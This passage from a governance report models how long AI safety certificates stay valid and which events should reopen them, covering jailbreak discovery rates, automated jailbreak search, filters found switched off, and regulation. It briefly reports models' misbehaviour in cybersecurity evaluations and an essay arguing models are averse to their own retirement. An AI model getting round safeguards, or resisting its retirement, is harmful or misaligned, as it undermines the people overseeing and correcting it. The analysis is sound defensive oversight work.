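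AI differs from these fields more in its attackers than in its measurements. Accidents such as fires don't adapt to safeguards, and an accidental detonation can start only somewhere in a fairly small piece of explosive, so nuclear weapon designers had a limited space to search for the worst starting point. Jailbreakers can try any text they like and build on each other's work. Chip attackers also learn from earlier attacks, but EUCLEAK requires the right equipment and physical access to each victim's device. A published jailbreak requires neither, so one discovery can do more damage to an AI certificate than to a chip certificate. This is a reason to watch for new attacks between scheduled tests.

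Governments also have more control over warheads than over the other products. The US government owned every nuclear artillery shell and could order all of them into storage. NIST can tell federal agencies to stop using a key length, but it can't remove keys of that length from a private company's server. The government likewise can't remove old YubiKeys or downloaded model weights from private hands.

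Dual validation would be among the easiest practices to copy, because it doesn't depend on a formula or a slow pace of change. A second laboratory would get the weights, the transcripts and all earlier results. It should choose its own methods, because working only from a shared list of attacks would risk repeating the mistake behind EUCLEAK. The main obstacle is access, since the weapons laboratories have a legal right to each other's data, whereas outside AI evaluators depend on what developers allow them.

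## Setting the safety margin and the expiry date

Chip certificates last five years because certification bodies and businesses compromised on that figure. How long an AI verdict stays valid depends on how far the model was from danger when testers measured it and how fast better elicitation and attack methods are reducing that margin. A certifier can guess at both and state the guesses, which is a slightly better basis for an expiry date than a compromise. The calculation differs for inability claims and safeguard claims.

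### How long an inability claim lasts

The margin is the distance between the measured result and the danger threshold. It can be written as a ratio *B*, with the compute-equivalent gain as the unit. If *B* = 6, the model would need methods worth a sixfold increase in training computation to reach the threshold. Suppose that methods improve by a factor of *m* each year. After *t* years they have improved by a factor of *m*^*t*, and the margin is gone when *m*^*t* = *B*. Taking logarithms gives the life of the certificate in years:

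*t* = ln *B* / ln *m*.

With *B* = 6 and *m* = 5, this is 1.79/1.61 = 1.11 years, or about 13 months. With *m* = 20, it is about 7 months.

Both values of *m* are assumptions, because nobody has measured the yearly rate for a frozen model. They are based on the gains from single techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, most of which were above 5 and some above 20. Using them as yearly rates assumes that one new technique of that size arrives every year and adds its full effect to the techniques already in use. At the rough estimate from the maths verifiers, a little under threefold a year, the same margin would last about 21 months.

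The original testers may also have under-elicited the model. If they missed a factor of *e*, the real margin is *B*/*e*, and the certificate lasts ln(*B*/*e*) / ln *m* years. With *e* = 2, the 13 months become about 8 and the 7 months become about 4. A missed factor of 2 shortens the certificate's life by the same amount however large the margin is, about 5 months at *m* = 5 and 3 months at *m* = 20.

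A developer who wants a certificate to last for a given time can rearrange the formula to find the minimum margin, which is *e* × *m*^*t*.

| Length of certificate | *m* = 5, no test error | *m* = 5, hidden factor of 2 | *m* = 20, no test error | *m* = 20, hidden factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 years | 25 | 50 | 400 | 800 |
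| 5 years | 3,125 | 6,250 | 3.2 million | 6.4 million |

On these assumptions, a two-year certificate makes sense only for a model very far below the threshold, and a five-year certificate rarely makes sense at all.

A certificate's term should start when the testers finalize their methods, which may be well before anyone signs it. If a team finalizes its prompts and scaffolds in January and the developer issues the verdict in April, three months of the margin are already gone. If a certificate lasts four months and a careful re-test takes two, the re-testers have to begin halfway through to finish before it expires.

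Test results are usually given as the share of tasks solved, so someone has to convert the margin into a score. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of passed tasks at which a model counts as dangerous. For tasks that no bare model can do, the certifier can work directly in percentage points. Suppose a model solves 45% of the tasks, give or take 10 points, and the threshold is 65%. If methods add 12 points a year, the measured gap of 20 points will last 20 months, but allowing for error leaves 10 points, which will last only 10 months.

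All of this depends on steady improvement, which may not continue. Davidson and colleagues ask whether there is a ceiling on the total improvement that post-training techniques can add. Nobody has established one, but if researchers did so for a class of tasks and it was lower than *B*, better methods would no longer be a reason to give an inability claim about those tasks an expiry date.

### How long a safeguard claim lasts

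Suppose that it takes *H* expert hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that each hour of searching has the same small chance of success, 1/*H*. The chance that *n* hours in a row all fail is (1 − 1/*H*)^*n*, which is very close to exp(−*n*/*H*) when *H* is large. If attackers together spend *h* hours a month on the search, the chance that at least one of them succeeds within *t* months is

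1 − exp(−*ht*/*H*).

If *H* = 2,000 and *h* = 100 (again invented figures), the average wait for a break is 20 months, but the chance of a break reaches 10% after only about 2 months. If automating the search cuts *H* tenfold, to 200, the chance reaches 10% in about 6 days. A fall of that size is plausible, since Anthropic's automated search took a day or two to match or beat what bounty hunters had found over weeks or months.

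| Time since the test | Chance of a break, *H* = 2,000 | Chance of a break, *H* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 39% |
| 2 months | 10% | 63% |
| 6 months | 26% | 95% |
| 12 months | 45% | Over 99% |

The certifier has to decide how much risk to accept before reading off a date. At 5%, the first column gives one month.

It is hard to show that *H* is as high as 2,000 hours. Red-teamers who search for *N* hours and find nothing can conclude with 95% confidence only that *H* is above about *N*/3, so they would need about 6,000 hours of searching without success. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) expected red-teaming a dangerous model to take world-class experts at least many dozens of hours per topic. A hundred such hours without success would support an *H* of about 33 hours. At that *H*, if attackers spent 100 hours a month, the risk would reach 10% in about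 a day. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which took seven hours, implies an even lower *H*.

*H* is also unlikely to stay constant, because attackers publish what they learn. If it starts at 2,000 and halves every six months, the chance of a break within a year is 73%, compared with 45% if it stays at 2,000. The other quantity, *h*, is mostly guesswork, because nobody outside criminal groups knows how many hours they spend, and the number can jump when a model becomes popular or someone offers a prize.

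For a hosted model, these figures are a reason to certify the repair process along with the safeguards. With *H* = 2,000 and *h* = 100, attackers find a break about once every 20 months. If the developer notices and fixes each one within three days, the system is vulnerable roughly 0.5% of the time, and only about 5% even if finding a break takes a tenth of the effort. Anthropic's 2023 policy sets a standard of this kind for its more dangerous models. It commits the company to fixing a newly discovered weakness promptly, for example within half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it. This target is hard to meet when a jailbreak gives away a complete set of instructions in one conversation.

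### Why the two claims need different dates

In the examples above, the inability claim lasts 13 months and the safeguard claim lasts 2, partly because of the numbers chosen and partly because the two kinds of claim fail differently. As elicitation methods improve, they use up an inability claim's margin, so a certifier can estimate when it will run out and re-test along the way to see how much is left. A safeguard can go from fully intact to useless within a day, so its expiry date is set at the point where the accumulated risk of a break becomes too high to accept, even if no one has found one by then.

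The number of attackers affects the safeguard claim, since doubling *h* halves the time to any given level of risk. But an inability claim depends on the best method anyone has, so a thousand extra people using last year's scaffold don't bring the model closer to the threshold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy separated capability tests from red-teaming of safeguards. The capability tests were meant to measure the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, with refusals trained away. The red-teaming tested whether people could cause harm with the safeguards in place. A certificate that relies on claims about both capabilities and safeguards should give each claim its own expiry date. If the safeguard date passes first, the developer can renew that part without repeating weeks of capability tests.

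### Why progress in new models is the wrong rate

A certifier should not use estimates of yearly gains in AI training efficiency as the value of *m*, although they seem to be in the right unit. They measure how much less computation a developer needs each year to train a new model to the same level. Much of that progress comes from better model designs, training data and training methods, which do not improve a model that has already been trained.

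If new models improve mainly through better basic training, the efficiency figure is too high for a frozen model, and its certificate will expire sooner than it needs to. But a frozen model can also gain from things that don't affect training efficiency, such as a new hacking tool or a scaffold written for one kind of attack, and then the figure may be too low. Davidson and colleagues treat training efficiency and gains to existing models as separate rates.

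Anthropic's 2023 policy used a measure called effective compute, which mixes progress that helps only new models with progress that also helps existing ones. It is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training and fine-tuning techniques had not improved. A new model's effective compute therefore rises with more chips, better basic training and better fine-tuning. An existing model can benefit from only some of the fine-tuning improvements.

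Progress in new models affects old certificates in other ways. A stronger model can write better jailbreaks, which lowers *H*, and it can serve as a teacher when someone fine-tunes an older model. The certifier should count these effects where they occur and measure them on the frozen model.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic tried using a numerical margin. Under its 2023 policy, it designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

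The buffer's main purpose was to stop a model in training from passing the threshold between two tests. It was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue while the testers worked. Anthropic also relied on the buffer after release. If testers turned out to have under-elicited a released model, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

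The same buffer therefore had to cover both further training and better methods. In the worst case, training could use up almost a factor of 4 before the next test, leaving 6/4 = 1.5 for better methods. By the formula above, a margin of 1.5 lasts three months at *m* = 5, the same as the interval between tests, and about seven weeks at *m* = 20. Anthropic foresaw part of this problem, writing that more dangerous models might need a more conservative buffer to allow for the pace of new elicitation techniques.

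The policy also shows how Anthropic turned the buffer into a score. To test whether a model could operate and spread without human help, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate considerably with little effort. The warning level was passing half of the tasks, which Anthropic described as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer. It gave no calculation linking 50% of the tasks to a factor of 6.

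The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy lists where the company fell short in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, the tests had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said it had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about buffers. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

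Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or keeping the best of several attempts. If chain-of-thought prompting gives a more than ninefold gain, the higher of the estimates from Davidson and colleagues, a test without it could miss a gain larger than the whole sixfold margin.

The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because the teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A hurried test has a larger *e*, but a longer interval uses up more margin. Three months of progress uses up a factor of between 1.5 (at *m* = 5) and 2.1 (at *m* = 20), and six months uses up between 2.2 and 4.5. If the slower tests reduce the hidden error from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, that improvement roughly offsets the additional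 loss of margin at *m* = 5 but is smaller than the loss at *m* = 20.

Anthropic maintained that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A critic who had compared the old and new policies didn't believe this, because the company had just admitted that its tests were missing some techniques. An employee who had worked on the policy then clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The critic had already accepted that the risk of crossing a threshold was low, so the disagreement was about whether the company had described its tests accurately.

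In the formula's terms, the employee was arguing that *e* was smaller than *B*. That is a fair argument when a model is obviously far below the threshold, as both sides thought these models were. It can justify a verdict on the day of the test despite the gaps, but it doesn't help set the expiry date, which depends on *B*/*e*. Anthropic had no confident estimate of *B*, and it could learn *e* only by running the techniques it had left out. The critic thought six months was fine for the time being, but not once models came closer to being dangerous or progress sped up.

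In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measured improvements in elicitation in calendar time, because the company still had no way to measure their effect more precisely. The policy has changed several times since then, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

### What other developers allow for

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, checked whether other companies had done better. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. One criterion covers enhancements after training. For a high score, a developer has to either explain how it includes them in its tests, or state the size of its margin for later techniques and justify that size with forecasts based on past progress. Another criterion covers how often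 the developer repeats its tests.

| Developer | Allowing for post-training enhancements | Schedule for repeating tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon, Cohere and xAI | 0% | 0% |

Half of the developers scored zero on enhancements, and a score of 50% means that important gaps remain. Scores in the two columns are only weakly related. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but its framework doesn't explain how later techniques would affect a result. A customer can tell from the framework when the next test is due, but not whether the last test left a large enough safety margin to wait that long.

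Frameworks give even fewer of the numbers that a safeguard claim needs, so an outsider can't estimate *H* or *h* from them. No developer scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for tracking changes in the outside world, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more in private or less than it promised. They count the dropping of Anthropic's 2023 escalation procedure, which mentioned a numerical buffer, among the changes that lowered the company's score, but Anthropic had been unable to establish that buffer with any confidence. A high score shows that a developer has committed to a margin, but a certifier still has to find out whether anyone measured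 it. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

### Methods that improve in jumps

The main objection to both formulas is that methods improve in unpredictable jumps, like the one in Gemini 2.5 Pro's Olympiad results, rather than at a steady rate. Davidson and colleagues think some of the techniques they surveyed, such as taking the most common answer, were probably one-time gains, while tools, training data and scaffolds have more room to improve. Most of the surveyed techniques would have nearly used up or exceeded a sixfold margin on the benchmarks that suited them best.

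In its 2025 policy, Anthropic undertook to check that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This is an understandable limit on what testers can promise, but a surprising advance could make a certificate wrong without warning.

A certifier can account for jumps by using the formula for safeguards. Suppose that an advance large enough to use up the whole margin arrives once every two years on average, at unpredictable times. The inability certificate that seemed good for 13 months would then have a chance of 1 − exp(−13/24), or about 42%, of failing early. The chance of such an advance within six months is 22%. A larger margin helps because fewer advances are big enough to use it up, but the rate of one every two years is no better established than the values of *m*.

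The best reply to the objection is that others can check and correct a stated margin. Suppose a certificate gives *B* = 6, *m* = 5 and no allowance for test error. After six months, a re-test shows that new methods have improved the model's results fourfold, which is a yearly rate of 4² = 16. The remaining margin of 1.5 will last less than two months if that rate continues. The certifier can shorten the certificate and use a higher *m* for similar models. If the certificate had stated only that the model was "sufficiently far" below the threshold, the re-test would not have contradicted it, and there would have been no figure to revise.

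This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but it doesn't protect anyone who is harmed between the jump and the correction. How much that matters depends on whether the developer can still act. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need less of a buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can cut off a risky use. For weights already downloaded, the margin alone has to cover the jump. A one-year certificate at *m* = 5 that also had to remain valid through a single twentyfold advance would need a margin of 100.

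## Choosing the events that reopen a certificate before it expires

An expiry date can allow for steady progress in methods, but not for a sudden jump like the one in Gemini 2.5 Pro's Olympiad results. A certificate therefore also needs triggers, events that reopen it before it expires. Under most existing rules, the developer has to test again when it changes the system by training the model further, giving it new tools or opening it to new users. A frozen model in an unchanged product never triggers a new test under these rules, however much better people become at eliciting its abilities or getting past its safeguards.

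Some rules are triggered by a date or an incident. Rules triggered by a change in elicitation or attack methods are the most useful for a frozen model, but they are rare. The table compares versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's law SB 53 and the auditing scheme that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026.

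| Rule | Date | Change to the system | Incident | Change in methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2 (2025) | Safeguards re-approved yearly | Fourfold growth in effective compute | At an officer's discretion | Every six months, as a stand-in |
| Version 3.4 (2026) | Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | None | None |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Every six months, with exceptions | Change in abilities, tools or use | Serious incidents and near misses | Better evaluation methods |
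| SB 53 (2025) | Yearly review of the company's framework | New or substantially modified model | Report within 15 days | None |
| Live certification (proposed 2026) | Once or twice a year for slow-changing matters | Releases, further training, changed settings | Serious incidents | Left open |

### Anthropic's six-month rule and what replaced it

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checked whether any new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a full assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no better measure. A model that qualified needed a full assessment, ideally within about a month.

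As written, this rule could force a re-test of a model whose weights had not changed. But elapsed time was a crude measure of progress in methods, since six months in which nobody published anything useful counted the same as six months that included Huang and Yang's pipeline. The wording also left a loophole. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, which could be read to mean that each new release restarted the six-month count for every older model. An old model might then never qualify for a re-test as long as the company kept assessing newer and stronger ones.

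Version 2.2 also asked for informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve, and of how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk. A certifier could use even a rough forecast as a trigger for reopening a certificate. Suppose the model solves 20% of the tasks and the testers expect 30% by the next round, six months later. If someone publishes a method after two months that raises the score to 45%, the forecast was too low, and the certifier no longer has a good reason to wait another four months for the next round.

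For models that needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk, and then review that evidence regularly. One suggested source was the response to jailbreak bounties, which attract new attacks. Reviewing that response came close to using new attack methods as a trigger for reopening a certificate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced these rules with Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. A frozen model therefore appears in every report for as long as the company offers it, which narrows the loophole in version 2.2. But the policy requires Anthropic only to document the test results it already has for each model, not to run new tests.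 The company also expects to analyse similar models together.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2. All other models share a subsection of about one page, which leaves very little room for new results on each older model. A customer who relies on one of them should ask Anthropic when it last tested that model and with which methods.

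Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it discovers that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared a new public model only with those in the latest Risk Report. Version 3.4 compares it with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, including in the reports it publishes with new models, so fewer releases require a separate analysis. Neither version treats a new elicitation or attack method as a reason for an update.

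An event in October 2026 shows the effect of this omission. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished building its automated jailbreak search system on 6 October. The system finds jailbreaks much faster than human bounty hunters do, which weakens any safety verdict based on how long the hunters needed. Anthropic didn't have to update its August verdicts, because no model had become more capable. The August report came out on the 14th, so the next one could appear as late as mid-February 2027, more than four months after the system was finished. Anthropic can retrain its filters on the new jailbreaks in the meantime, so its protections may well improve before it publishes a new verdict.

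By mid-February, the verdict would describe models as they stood seven months earlier. Under the assumptions above for inability claims, seven months of better methods would shrink a safety buffer by a factor of 2.6 at *m* = 5 and 5.7 at *m* = 20. The higher figure is nearly all of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic abandoned in 2024.

Other developers have also moved away from fixed intervals. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, aimed to retest models after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but SaferAI's 2025 review gave the company a low score for its schedule of repeat tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also applied to existing models when their deployment conditions changed significantly, for instance when OpenAI released a model's weights. OpenAI also wanted testers to use the best available scaffolds, but a scaffold published after the test is not a change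 in deployment conditions.

### Verdicts that changed when the model had not

In 2026, several safety verdicts were revised because of new information, although the models they covered had not changed. Anthropic's August risk report contained two such revisions. In the first, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on biological and chemical weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Nobody noticed for 11 months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the changes for security professionals.

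The February verdict assumed that the filters were on, but they were off for some of the traffic when the company published it. Nobody had found a better attack, and re-testing the main product with the latest jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem. An automatic comparison between the filter settings in every channel and those in the certificate could have revealed it on the first day.

The second revision concerned misalignment, where the August report raised the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. An incident during a test can therefore reopen a verdict before anyone outside is harmed. Incidents are a less dependable trigger for misuse, because someone with a working jailbreak for weapons questions has every reason to hide it, and the first visible incident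 could be an attack.

An outside reviewer, METR, then questioned a third verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was looking back at the same models on the same date, with access to a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

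This verdict was open to dispute partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post. A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer register improvement. Saturation should by itself be enough to reopen a certificate. If a model solved 40% of the tasks when certified and newer methods raise that to 97%, the test can't measure any remaining margin, and the certifier needs harder tasks before making any further claim about how far the model is from danger.

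In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trustees don't have to wait for a listed event, so they could request a review because of a new jailbreak or scaffold, but they would first have to hear about it and understand why it matters.

### What European and American rules require

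Safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The American laws have much the same gap as the frameworks. The European code is better, though its wording gives developers a lot of discretion.

Signatories of the code write a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. Under Measure 7.6 of the July 2025 text, they update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. Examples include a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one, and a material change in the model's tools or use. Another example is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods or casts doubt on the original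 tests. This last trigger can apply to a model whose weights have not changed.

The same measure calls for updates at least every six months on a signatory's most capable models, unless a model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. A developer could argue that a frozen model's abilities are by definition unchanged, and so avoid the six-month update for the kind of model this report is about. A material improvement in methods would still trigger an update, but the developer judges whether an improvement is material and only has to finish the update within a reasonable time.

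Signing the code is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines. The Act requires developers of the riskiest of these models to evaluate them with protocols that reflect the state of the art. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, which are also the most likely to have certificates based on outdated methods.

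California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The yearly review covers the framework, so a developer can complete it without retesting old models. Incident reports don't require a retest either, and a published jailbreak would not normally count as an incident, because the law's definition covers events such as deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model.

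New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A yearly audit at least gives an outsider a regular chance to ask about old models. But if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, and the framework requires re-tests only after changes to the system, an unchanged model could pass every year on its original results.

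The US Defense Department uses a similar rule for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires new testing when a weapon system changes after its initial operational tests. Those initial tests have to consider adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, but testers can include only the countermeasures they can think of. If an enemy later invents a new way to deceive an unchanged weapon, the rule doesn't require another test.

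### Certificates that lapse when their assumptions fail

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose live certification, in which a certificate remains valid only while its assumptions hold. The auditor lists the conditions the verdict depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, and defines what would count as a material change. If a condition fails, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it.

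How often something is checked depends on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would each prompt a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the system's settings and how people use it. Brundage and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, where an organisation has to apply for an amended certificate if a change in its activities means it no longer meets the requirements.

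Anthropic has built a prototype of one tool that such a scheme would need. The tool, for inference verification, checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began to sign all of its internal model traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault (Anthropic doesn't describe it further). A certifier with access to such a tool could confirm every hour that a model's weights hadn't changed, but the tool wouldn't detect that someone had published a universal jailbreak for the model.

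Brundage and colleagues' example conditions all concern the developer's system, and the fast-changing things they want to monitor are the system and its users. They acknowledge that there is no agreed trigger for re-certification, such as a minimum change in capability. AI auditors have no equivalent of the thresholds financial auditors use to decide which errors are material.

Live certification can still work for a frozen model if the certificate includes conditions about the outside world. An inability claim could require that no public method raises the model's success rate on hacking tasks above 45%. A safeguard claim could require that no known jailbreak gets real help on more than a stated share of requests. Someone then has to watch for new methods and test them, because software that monitors the developer's servers can't detect how a method in a new preprint would affect the model.

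### Triggers based on methods

The table proposes five triggers that a certifier could use now. Each begins with a quick check, because a full re-test takes weeks.

| Event | Quick check | Reopen the certificate if | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large published gain on the same weights or a similar model | Run the method on about 25 reserve tasks | The gain uses up half the margin | The original testers already used the technique |
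| A jailbreak that works on a related model | Try it on the certified system | It gets real help on most requests in any one domain | The two models have different safeguards |
| A much faster way to search for jailbreaks | Run it for a day or two | It finds a universal jailbreak sooner than the certificate assumed | It works only on filters the developer has since replaced |
| Cheaper computation | Compare current prices with the certificate's scores at larger budgets | The assumed attacker can afford a dangerous score | Only very large buyers get the new price |
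| A stronger model that anyone can download | Have it write jailbreaks for the certified system | Its success rate exceeds the certificate's limit | The new model is better at general tests but not at attacks |

It is reasonable to reopen a certificate when a published gain uses up half the margin, because that leaves time to re-test. With a sixfold margin, half on a logarithmic scale is a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.4 would last nearly seven months at *m* = 5 and between three and four months at *m* = 20, so a careful two-month re-test could still finish before the margin ran out. Waiting for a published fivefold gain would leave a factor of only 1.2, which would last about three weeks at *m* = 20.

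The trigger should also cover gains on similar models, because researchers rarely publish results for a two-year-old model. Huang and Yang's pipeline worked on models from three companies, so a certifier responsible for a fourth company's model could reasonably have tried it. The trigger should depend on the certificate's subject too, since a method that relies on immediate feedback is more relevant to a hacking certificate than to a biology one.

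For safeguards, the most useful trigger is a successful attack on an older or newer version of the model from the same developer. The jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on V4-Pro, and a tester needed only about 15 minutes to find out. A certifier should try such an attack on the certified model within a day of learning about it. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a small change to the wording might make the jailbreak work, so the certifier should let a red-teamer spend a few hours adapting it before deciding that the certificate can stand.

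A certifier can define the price trigger on the day of certification if the testers ran the model at several token budgets. Suppose the model reached a dangerous score with 50 million tokens per attempt but not with 5 million, and the assumed attacker can spend $10 per attempt. The certifier could then set the certificate to reopen when running 50 million tokens through the model costs $10 or less. The certifier doesn't have to predict new techniques, and the quick check requires no new test because the testers have already seen what the model does at the larger budget.

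Attacks tend to succeed more often as the attacking model's general test scores approach the target's, so a certifier could run the quick check whenever the best freely available model's scores catch up with the certified model's. Individual targets vary a great deal, so the certifier should use the scores only to decide when to test.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Researchers constantly publish new prompts, scaffolds and jailbreaks, and most will not affect a given certificate. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors not to overreact to changes. A certifier who orders a full re-test after every promising preprint will run out of money and may stop paying attention.

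Published gains can mislead for the same reasons a re-test score can, such as leaked tasks, a lenient judge or a newer model inside the scaffold. The researchers may also have compared their method with a very weak baseline. A certifier should read the paper before paying for a test, because doing so can rule out some of these problems.

Two quick checks are better than one, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 possibly relevant methods appear in a year and five of them undermine the certificate. The first check catches 90% of the methods that matter and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so on average it produces 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. If the certifier repeats the check on different tasks, with the same error rates, about four correct alarms and one false one remain. The certifier then needs five full re-tests a year instead of 14.

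These figures hold only if the two checks make independent mistakes. If both use the same leaked tasks or the same lenient judge, the second will mostly repeat the first's errors. A check on 25 tasks is also imprecise. For a model that solves about 45% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way, so a smaller gain can easily go unnoticed. A certifier whose model is only 10 points below the threshold should use more tasks or go straight to a full re-test.

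The certifier should keep a record of what each trigger has found. Anthropic ran an oversight process on a sample of its training data and stopped running it routinely after it found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught (Anthropic says a later re-run also found nothing). Dropping a check for this reason is reasonable when it duplicates others, but riskier when it is the only one that would detect a rare event. Twelve months without a finding are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a serious new method arriving as often as once every four months.

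Developers should not be the only ones who can reopen a certificate, because they may lose sales if the result gets worse. Developers of security chips can avoid a re-assessment by not applying for one, and signatories of the EU code decide for themselves whether a new method is material. A certifier could accept evidence from anyone and commit to answering within a fixed period, say 10 working days, with the result of a quick check or a reason for not running one. Researchers who discover a jailbreak would then also have somewhere to report it, provided the certifier can protect them from legal threats and keep the details confidential.

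Triggers can't replace scheduled re-tests, because some people keep their methods secret and quick checks miss some published methods. Suppose a re-tester looks at a model every six months and a serious jump in methods can happen at any time. On average, the next scheduled re-test begins three months after a jump. If triggers detect four out of five jumps within two weeks, the average delay falls to about one month (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3). More than half of that month comes from the one jump in five that only the scheduled re-test can catch.

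## Deciding what to do when the re-test gives a worse result

If a re-test gives a higher score that is still below the danger threshold, the verdict can stand, but the certifier can shorten the validity period to match the remaining margin. If the score is above the threshold, or red-teamers have broken the safeguards, someone has to change how people use the model or stop them from using it. The options depend mainly on who controls the weights.

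### Remedies for hosted, downloaded and isolated models

The developer of a hosted model has the most options. Besides retraining the filters, it can limit risky work to customers whose identity it has checked, remove tools such as code execution, or cap the tokens an account can use on one task. A cap helps against attacks that need many tokens, although an attacker may spread the work over several accounts or buy access from an illegal reseller.

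The developer can also set a withdrawal date. If a margin of 1.5 remains and methods improve fivefold a year, the developer can give customers about three months to move. If no margin remains, the restrictions have to take effect before the notice period begins. Developers already retire old models, and some people object. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful to them. A developer who takes this seriously could keep a withdrawn model running for a few vetted researchers.

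Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The developer can stop offering new downloads and warn companies that run copies to add filters, but neither step stops an attacker who already has a copy. The remaining remedy is to protect the likely targets, for instance by fixing the software weaknesses that the model can find.

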